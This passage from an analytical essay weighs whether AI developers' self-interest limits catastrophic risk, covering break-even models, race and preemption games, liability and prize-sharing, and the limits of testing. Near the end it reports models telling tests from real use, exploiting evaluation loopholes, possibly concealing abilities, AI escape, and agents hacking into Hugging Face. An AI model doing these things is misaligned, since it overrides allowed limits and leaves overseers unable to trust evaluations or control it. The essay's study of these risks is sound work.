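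Greater patience can lower or raise the limit, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. In the version with infinite consumption, Jones lowers the rate at which people discount the future, so that distant years count for more. If AI does not reduce deaths, the limit at a γ of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because people place more value on the future that a disaster would destroy. If AI halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because people also place more value on the extra years of life.

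Jones acknowledges that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the limits. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to include ordinary growth without AI and the safety gained by pausing. Ordinary growth makes the gamble less attractive, because people who decline it still get richer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. In the corrected results, a pause is best under some assumptions.

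### What safety is worth below the limit

A person who would accept a large risk if she had to may still pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

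If the 1 percent risk is spread over two decades, Jones estimates that spending 5 percent of national output a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if people place no value on future generations. The figure varies a lot with the assumptions. According to a summary in Klement's investment newsletter, the best level of spending is 5.9 percent if safety measures remove a fifth of the risk rather than half, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

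In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them.

These results support the self-protection argument less than they seem to, because they describe what a whole country should pay for everyone's safety. An executive who values her own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure, would pay up to $10 million to reduce her risk of death by one percentage point. That would fund a lot of testing, but it would not cover months of lost revenue at a large AI company.

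### When the prize is a longer life

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that people now alive should accept a high risk. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction. In the 2026 paper, he sets aside future generations and asks when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would best serve those who already exist.

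Some writers have compared building such an AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. (Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is among the works he cites for this, so at least one chief executive has written about the medical prize.)

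His simplest calculation uses the break-even rule. He assumes that people today have 40 years left to live on average, and that success would keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then gives people a longer expected life than never launching if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent.

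Bostrom writes in the paper on his website that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but he calls the same conclusion only "plausible" in the version on a discussion forum.

The rest of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about how long to wait, and its forum version includes tables of the best delay for various starting risks and rates of safety progress. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about eight months. The delay is so short because the first year's work removes about 2 percentage points of risk, while an average person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in that year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.4 years.

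Several changes to the assumptions make people more or less patient:

- If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the eight months become 2.6 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring count for less.
- If life after success is also twice as good as life today, the same people should launch at once.
- If extra years lose some of their value as life gets longer, the best delay is 1.1 years.

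Under the last of these assumptions, people launch while the risk is still 17.9 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, they wait 8.4 years and launch at 20.6 percent. If safety work halves the risk each year, they launch at about 4 percent from either starting point. People who care only about their own lives would therefore accept roughly a one in five chance of killing everyone when safety research is slow, but a much smaller chance when it is fast.

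Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system instead of guessing what it will be like. In one version, such a system exists today, and its risk falls quickly for about 16 months and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the best pause is less than four months. If it starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best pause is about 16 months, when the easy improvements run out. Bostrom therefore favors "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

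He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests catch a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the same version, if people don't initially know how dangerous the system is, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. Across his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch with testing ranges from 4.2 to 20.6 percent.

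Age matters in Bostrom's account for the same reason as in the two women's case. He concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since an old person might want to wait for her grandchildren's sake and a young person might want to hurry for her parents'. A developer who fears ageing would have less reason to take chances with AI if longevity research succeeded without it. If the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before anyone launched a superintelligence, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years in the version with a finished system.

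### Objections to the high limits

Bostrom himself gives a good reason to doubt the highest figures. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even with an extra $10,000 if they won. Under the basic break-even rule, the possible gain and loss in years cancel out exactly, so the money should persuade people to accept. That most would refuse suggests that they value the years they already expect more than the years they might gain.

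Bostrom allows for this by setting γ to 0.26 for years of life, which he describes as typical of studies in health economics. Applied directly to the length of a person's remaining life, this figure lowers the limit from 50 to 40 percent for doubling it, and from 67 to 56 percent for extending it from 40 years to 120. These limits are still very high. It is hard to believe that many healthy people would take a 40 percent chance of dying today to double their remaining years. Bostrom also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He uses it to show that old people value more life, but it also suggests that they are reluctant to give up the life they have.

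The benefit is also uncertain, because no AI has reversed ageing and a safe superintelligence might fail to do it. But this doubt lowers the limit less than one might expect. If success had only a 10 percent chance of giving people another 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, they would live another 176 years on average, and the limit would still be 77 percent. A small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate this kind of calculation, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the result.

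Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, rejects Bostrom's conclusion even though he has a personal interest in living longer. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Other critics object that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that goes on after them. Someone who wants these things would see disaster as worse than losing her own remaining years, so she would accept less danger. Bostrom agrees that his analysis leaves out a lot, including the interests of people who might live in the future, and writes that it does not by itself support any particular policy. The surgery comparison also overlooks that a developer, unlike a patient, risks other people's lives.

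The self-protection argument assumes that a developer who fears death will avoid a system that might kill her. But a developer who fears dying of old age may build such a system in the hope that it will extend her life. Bostrom's reasoning could lead a developer to that choice even if he is wrong about what humanity should do. Nobody has shown that many developers reason this way, and someone can want to cure disease without being willing to risk death for it.

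### People who might not mind

The preference premise fails more completely if a developer sees something good in the disaster. Suppose an executive's ordinary future is worth 100 to her and a successful launch would make it worth 110. If disaster is worth zero, she would accept up to about a 9 percent chance of it. If she found the arrival of superhuman AI so interesting that even a fatal outcome was worth 50, she would accept up to about 17 percent. If a fatal outcome was worth 100 or more to her, she would launch at any risk.

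Elon Musk's 2025 remark that he would like to be alive to see AI's arrival, even if it turned out badly, may express a mild form of this attitude. He was presenting Grok 4, his company's latest AI model, and also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying" (Hetzner 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, takes the remark as a sign of something like "reckless indifference". That may be too harsh. Musk did not say how bad an outcome he had in mind, or that he would run any particular risk to see it. A person who thinks AI is coming whatever he does might say the same thing out of resignation.

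Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly goes further. *The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes an argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Musk warned that machines might make humans extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk testified in court in April 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult (Fortune, 2026). He dated that conversation to 2015, as does a news report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

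Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, and he has an interest in presenting himself as the defender of humanity, but his is not the only account of Page's views. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay that draws on Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page therefore probably expressed a view like this in private. All of these accounts come from other people, though, and none shows that he would accept his own death or his family's.

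A few researchers have defended similar ideas openly. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued that AI will eventually succeed humanity and that people should plan for this rather than resist it. Hugo de Garis, a retired AI researcher, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines that might exterminate it. He sided with the builders but admitted he was torn. Sutton's position is milder, since a person can accept a gradual succession over generations without accepting a disaster that kills everyone now.

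Nobody seems to have measured how common these views are among people who build AI. The Wall Street Journal essay calls a willingness to see humanity pushed aside "a niche position in the AI world", but one with influential believers. Alexander also discusses effective accelerationists, members of an online movement for faster technological progress, some of whom don't care whether AI replaces humans. Hetzner mentions that the investor Peter Thiel struggled to say whether he would prefer the human race to endure. These examples became known because they were startling, so they are poor evidence of what a typical developer thinks. The self-protection argument is probably right that most developers want to survive, but it can still fail if one of the exceptions controls a powerful system.

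Even someone who welcomes humanity's replacement by AI may have reasons to be careful. Page reportedly hoped that the best minds would win, and a system that killed everyone and then did nothing worthwhile would disappoint him too. He would want safety measures that made the successor intelligent or conscious, and perhaps kind, but he would have less reason to support measures that kept humans in control of it.

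## How competition weakens the fear of a shared disaster

Even a developer who badly wants to stay alive may take risks that she would refuse if she had no rivals. The economist Thomas Schelling described similar behavior among ice hockey players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). After a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he did not wear one. A third player told Newsweek that it was foolish to play without a helmet, but he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't." He expected that everyone would wear one if the league required it, and that nobody would mind.

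Many hockey players went without helmets because they believed a helmet would make them play worse. Others feared ridicule, and the Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. A rule that made everyone wear a helmet would weaken all of these reasons, because no team would gain an edge and no player would look timid. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player is a coward for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players who skate without helmets almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret.

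Schelling separates two situations that can look the same from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better without a helmet whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone wore one. The players need an enforced rule, because anyone can gain by breaking a promise. In a coordination game, each player would wear a helmet if enough others did, and they go without only because each is waiting for the others. They still have to switch together, but afterwards nobody wants to switch back. Much of the dispute about AI developers is over which game they are playing.

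Competition weakens the self-protection argument more for AI developers than for hockey players. A helmet protects the player who wears it whatever the other players do, but a developer that cancels a dangerous system is still exposed to its rivals' systems, so it gains less from being careful alone.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how careful teams would be in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

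A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level s. The weaker team can let it win, which is worth s × (1 − e) on average. Alternatively, it can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below s minus the stronger team's lead, and its average payoff is then about s − lead. It has no reason to overtake if

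s − lead ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. If the leader takes more care than this, the weaker team will overtake it, so the leader chooses

s = lead/e

or complete safety if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Both teams would much rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, since losing to a working AI is worth 0.5 and a disaster is worth nothing. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because precautions only slow a team down in this model. If the two teams could bind themselves to complete safety, the stronger one would still win. Its average payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the weaker team's from 0.2 to 0.5. But a promise wouldn't be enough, because if the leader kept its word, the weaker team could break its own, win with a safety level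 of almost 0.8, and get 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The result depends heavily on enmity, meaning how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead allows complete safety. If it rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

### What teams know and how many there are

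Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than skipping precautions. The table shows the average chance of disaster that their formulas imply when enmity is 0.5.

| Highest possible capability | Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
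|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In this model, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble by skipping precautions, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to skip some to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters.

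Adding teams usually increases the danger because the leader's margin over the next team tends to shrink. The exception in the table is the slight fall from 5 to 4 percent, which occurs when teams know only their own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two.

Using this result to justify secrecy would be risky, because teams that hide their work from each other also find it harder to reach agreements. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which presents a later model with the same three levels of knowledge, cites research showing that ignorance can increase the risk. A developer that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

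More recent work also supports the finding about numbers. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled companies that divide resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter the race, each spends a larger share on speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. They also found that companies may keep racing even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a company would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

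### When a bigger disaster makes no difference

Fear of a terrible disaster may not make competitors in an AI race stop, though a supporter of the self-protection argument might expect it to. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they are in a similar position to a passenger who must board one of two planes that are equally likely to crash. However afraid he is of flying, the passenger may as well take the plane with better seats.

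His model has two players, which he treats as states such as the United States and China, though he expects the main result to hold for a larger number of players, including companies. Whoever launches first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π its AI works and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. Their average payoffs are

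Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same for both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels out. Launching first is better than following if the prize is larger than

I/((1 − 2S)π)

which is the preemption threshold. But launching is better than a world in which nobody launches only if the leader's payoff is above zero, so the prize must be larger than

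(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

which Tan calls the survival threshold.

Suppose the follower gets nothing, the cost is 10 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of working. Preemption then starts at a prize of 12.5, however large the loss from a disaster would be. But launching is worth its risk only when the prize is above 37.5 if that loss would be 100, or above 262.5 if it would be 1,000.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". For instance, with a prize of 30 and a possible loss of 100, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20. A player that is sure the other will launch therefore launches first, even though it would prefer that neither did. If the possible loss is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 186 and the follower 200. In both cases, launching first is better by 14.

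The width of this region is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, so it grows from 25 to 250 as the possible loss rises from 100 to 1,000. In his May 2026 draft, Tan subtracts them in the reverse order, which gives a negative number that falls as the loss rises. His condition for the region to exist also doesn't follow from his formulas, because it includes the size of the prize. When the follower gets nothing, the formulas imply that the region exists for any disaster that causes a loss and has some chance of happening. These mistakes don't affect the cancellation.

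Tan contrasts this race with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In his model, a player that refrains from launching an AI gains no such safety, because the other player launches instead.

Tan also doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race. Such a "warning shot" might convince both players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but that added harm cancels out. This conclusion seems too strong, because an accident could also convince them that their systems are less likely to work. If their estimate of that probability fell from 80 to 50 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, since a prize is worth less to a player who is less likely to get it. Tan accepts that an accident could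 help if it led governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose.

### The belief that one's own company is the safest

The loss from disaster no longer cancels out if a developer thinks its rival is more likely to cause one. Suppose it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's only 60 percent. If a disaster would cost 100, launching first lowers the developer's expected loss from 40 to 20. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". When the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold becomes

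(I − D × (π_self − π_rival))/π_self

which is (10 − 100 × 0.2)/0.8, or −12.5. The developer would launch even if the prize were worthless, because it would expect to lose 30 by launching and 40 by letting its rival go first.

Greater fear now speeds up the race. With a possible loss of 100, a developer would launch even without a prize if it thought its system was more than 10 percentage points safer than its rival's. With a possible loss of 1,000, a difference of just over one point would be enough. The developers who most fear a disaster may therefore be in the greatest hurry, provided they think their own systems are slightly safer than their competitors'.

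Tan thinks the leaders of three AI companies reason this way. He says Dario Amodei wants Anthropic at the frontier so that it can influence safety standards across the industry, and that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. His third example is Sam Altman, who has argued that democratic countries need to lead in AI because the alternative is authoritarian control. Altman's argument is weaker evidence, because a person can prefer a democratic winner without thinking that its system is any less likely to go wrong.

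A company's staff see their own precautions every day and know their rivals' mainly from the outside, so several companies could sincerely believe that they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. Suppose two developers each give their own system an 80 percent chance of working and the other's 60 percent, when the true figure for both is 70 percent. With a prize of 5, neither would have any reason to launch first if it knew the true figure. Instead, both try to launch first, each thinking that it is protecting the world from the other's riskier system, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

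Distrust also adds competitors. By Musk's account, his quarrel with Page led to OpenAI, and he later founded xAI partly because he distrusted OpenAI. Whether or not he was right about his rivals, he added another company to the race. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, an additional competitor usually increases the danger.

Even if a developer really is safer than its rival, launching first reduces the risk only if winning lets it stop the rival from launching later. If it launches a system with a 20 percent chance of disaster and the rival then launches one with a 40 percent chance, the combined risk is 52 percent, compared with 40 percent if the first developer had stayed out. Tan avoids this problem by assuming that the winner dominates everyone else, but a company doesn't gain that much power by releasing a somewhat better model than its competitors.

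### Whether rivals would launch anyway

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases the usual excuse for racing as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." The excuse works in Tan's model because he assumes that the other player will certainly launch. Suppose instead that it launches with probability q, and that otherwise nobody does. If the follower gets nothing, a player should launch when the prize is larger than

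(I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π

The table applies this formula to the earlier example, in which launching costs 10 and the AI has an 80 percent chance of working.

| Chance that the rival launches anyway | Threshold if disaster costs 100 | Threshold if disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The loss cancels out completely only in the top row. When the possible loss is 1,000, a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back triples the threshold. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain a developer a good deal, unless somebody else is almost certain to go ahead.

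Tan also assumes that the rival's system would be just as dangerous. Yet he says the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research, so a rival that launches later could have a safer system. If stepping aside meant the rival launched with a 90 percent chance of success instead of 80 percent, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 25 for a loss of 100, and to 137.5 for a loss of 1,000. This is the saviour premium in reverse, and it gives a developer a selfish reason to let a slower, more careful rival win.

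A developer with many rivals has more reason to expect that one of them will launch. If each of four competitors has an 80 percent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all four hold back is only 41 percent.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose, simultaneously, between steady and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks. The country that develops it first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance of winning falls to x. Both also suffer a loss c if either accelerates.

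Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25 percent and c is 30. The average payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays steady | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay steady | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

If the rival stays steady, a country does best to stay steady too, because c is larger than the expected gain from a head start, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 20 in this case. If c were only 10, accelerating alone would be worth 70 rather than 50, and the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 30, mutual restraint is stable and the countries are in a coordination game, like hockey players who would wear helmets if the others did.

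Mutual acceleration is stable too. If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the loss whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model, and it should accelerate to get 30 instead of 10. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their game describes a time before the race began, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. The two models therefore differ mainly in what each player expects the other to do.

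Under these payoffs, a country should stay steady if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than the gain from a head start divided by the shared loss. In this example, that threshold is 20/30, or about 67 percent. If the shared loss were 1,000, it would be 2 percent. A worse disaster therefore makes restraint sensible even between players who hardly trust each other, which is the strongest support these models give to the self-protection argument. A developer that races anyway must be almost certain that somebody else is racing, expect a fairly small loss, or think it would be safer than its rivals.

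The shared loss would restrain players even more if two racers were more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for future work. If c were 30 with one country accelerating and 60 with both, a country whose rival accelerated would get 10 by staying steady and nothing by accelerating too. Staying steady would then be best whatever the rival did. This scenario is more realistic if competition makes each developer more careless, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*, than if one reckless developer is already as dangerous as two.

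Other researchers also think cooperation is possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the race between states a trust dilemma. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, racing would also bring a serious risk of war and of losing control of the AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes growing existential and systemic risks.

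Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. Abraham and colleagues also study two countries that repeatedly choose whether to accelerate and earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. This threat weakens as the end of the race approaches, because there is less future cooperation to lose. It also works only if steady development is profitable, which may not be true for a company that loses customers whenever a rival releases a better model.

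Each side also needs some way to check what the other is doing. Learning that a rival has kept its promise to go slowly gives a leader a reason to keep its own. The finding that ignorance makes a race safer concerns information about capability, since learning that a rival is nearly as capable can frighten a leader into cutting corners. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm a leader whose rival was far behind, but near the end of the race it could panic the laggard into launching an unsafe system.

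Most of these models treat countries as single players. Companies have more rivals, and they can only persuade governments to change their rules. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues is about companies, and it suggests that rivals won't always press ahead. According to UChicago Harris, if one company could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, especially when some companies' published policies allow them to relax their precautions if rivals don't match them. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure on them, just as hockey players voted for helmets they wouldn't choose to wear on their own.

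### Making it less attractive to go first

Tan proposes two ways to restore the effect of fear. One is private liability, a penalty that only the leader would pay. Since the follower would not share this loss, it would not cancel out. When the follower gets nothing, a penalty P that falls due if the system goes wrong raises the preemption threshold to

(I + (1 − π)P)/π

If each player could lose 100, a penalty of 100 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5 and close the suicide region. Tan recommends a penalty of twice the loss, because a launch endangers both players. That would raise the threshold to 62.5, the point at which the prize outweighs the two players' combined expected losses. But his calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, which would justify a much higher penalty if the players are companies.

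No court could collect such a penalty after everyone had died, so Tan would require developers to deposit the money beforehand. A developer would forfeit its deposit if it launched without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The deposit could therefore be smaller than his formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the developer pays only if its system fails. If launching without a certificate meant losing the deposit for sure, a deposit of 40 would deter the developer as much as a penalty of 200 with a 20 percent chance of failure.

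No one could afford even the smaller deposit for a disaster that could kill everyone. Tan admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work best for severe disasters that people could survive. A proposal in Lawfare would make the other AI companies cover damages that the responsible company couldn't pay. Smaller deposits would still help, but a developer that expected to dominate the world might be willing to lose the money.

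The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower got a quarter of it, the preemption threshold in the example would double to 25. If the follower got 40 percent, the threshold would reach 62.5, the same as with the full penalty. With an equal split, nobody would have a financial reason to go first. Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute very large profits from AI. The worse the possible disaster, the more the winner would have to share. If the possible loss were 1,000, the follower would need about 49 percent of the prize.

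Profits are easy to divide, but military power and the fame of having built the first superhuman AI are not. The losers would also have to trust the winner to pay them, even though Tan's model assumes that winning makes the winner powerful enough to ignore them.

Prize-sharing also does little to restrain a developer that believes it is the safest. Suppose again that it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of working and its rival's 60 percent, and that a disaster would cost it 100. Even if it had to give away half the prize, it would want to launch first however small the prize was, because it thinks this would halve the risk of disaster. Liability works better on such a developer. A penalty of 200 if its system failed would raise its preemption threshold from −12.5 to 37.5, so it would let its rival go first if the prize was below 37.5. But if the developer were right that its rival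 is less safe, the penalty would have stopped the safer of the two from launching, so the rival would need to face a penalty at least as large.

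## Whether a developer who wants safety can achieve it

A developer that fears its own system and has no rivals could still cause a disaster because it doesn't know how to prevent one. Fear can lead a company to spend more time and money on testing, but its engineers still have to know what to test for and what a good result looks like.

### Jet engines and learning from accidents

Yann LeCun answers that engineers work out how to make a machine safe as they build it. Taylor reports that at the Paris event in 2023, LeCun compared worries about human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He told Time that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning, and that imagining hundreds of ways for an engine to blow up takes far less skill than designing a reliable one. This is a fair point, because listing those failures in 1930 would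 not have shown that safe jets were impossible.

In a note on his answer, Time's editors wrote that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) puts the current rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights and points out that reaching it took decades, even though lives were at stake. It also argues that AI is advancing faster than human institutions can adapt, so nobody can rely on the same process to make it safe in time.

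The industry also learned from all those flights how safe its aircraft were. Demonstrating the bridge engineers' figure of 1 in 100,000 from trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, would require about 300,000 trials in a row without a failure. Airlines fly often enough to collect such evidence, but a developer deciding whether to launch the first superhuman AI would have no comparable record.

People who think AI could kill everyone reply that no one could learn from an accident that did so, so developers would have to prevent extinction the first time it became possible. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that they would also have to keep preventing it. If every new model carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving would fall below half at the 35th release.

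The counter-reply is that developers will probably see smaller failures first and learn enough from them to prevent large ones. This does happen with many faults. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died, and every other developer had a reason to check how well it isolated its own tests. But engineers can learn about a large failure from a small one only if the two have the same cause, as when a turbine blade cracks on a test stand and would also have cracked in the air. Developers can't learn how a stronger AI would escape by studying one that is too weak to do it, and fixing the weaker one's minor errors might make them wrongly confident that the stronger one is safe.

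LeCun also wants to prevent failures. He told Time that he would hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thinks designing those guardrails is somewhat like writing laws for people, though people do find loopholes in laws. In a later talk, which *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with large language models, which power today's chatbots and which developers make safe by fine-tuning. He also told Time that engineers hadn't begun to solve the safety problem for superintelligent systems, because they had no good design for such a system. If he is right on both points, a developer that became frightened tomorrow would have no proven way to make its systems safe.

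### What developers can measure

Developers can't learn from small failures they don't notice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability until the model was in use. According to the report, AI systems also improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

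Developers can still take precautions when they don't know whether a model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was sensible, and it counts in favour of the self-protection argument. But it also shows the limits of the tests, which left the companies unable to say whether the danger was real.

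Häggström gives two reasons why more testing may not solve the problem. The first is that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after OpenAI released it in 2023. The second is that a reassuring result is informative only if the model isn't concealing what it can do, which testers can't simply assume. Inspectors of aircraft engines don't have this second problem, because an engine doesn't run better when someone is watching it.

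His conclusion that the whole procedure is, strictly speaking, useless goes too far. A smoke alarm that sometimes fails still gives a useful warning when it sounds, though its silence isn't good evidence that there is no fire. Similarly, a test is informative when it finds a dangerous ability, but a developer who wants to launch is usually looking for tests that find nothing.

### The Trinity calculation

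Some experts in nuclear weapons research shared the danger they were assessing and had every reason to judge it correctly. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, describe how J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. They concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that the reaction would not happen.

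Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. But nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945.

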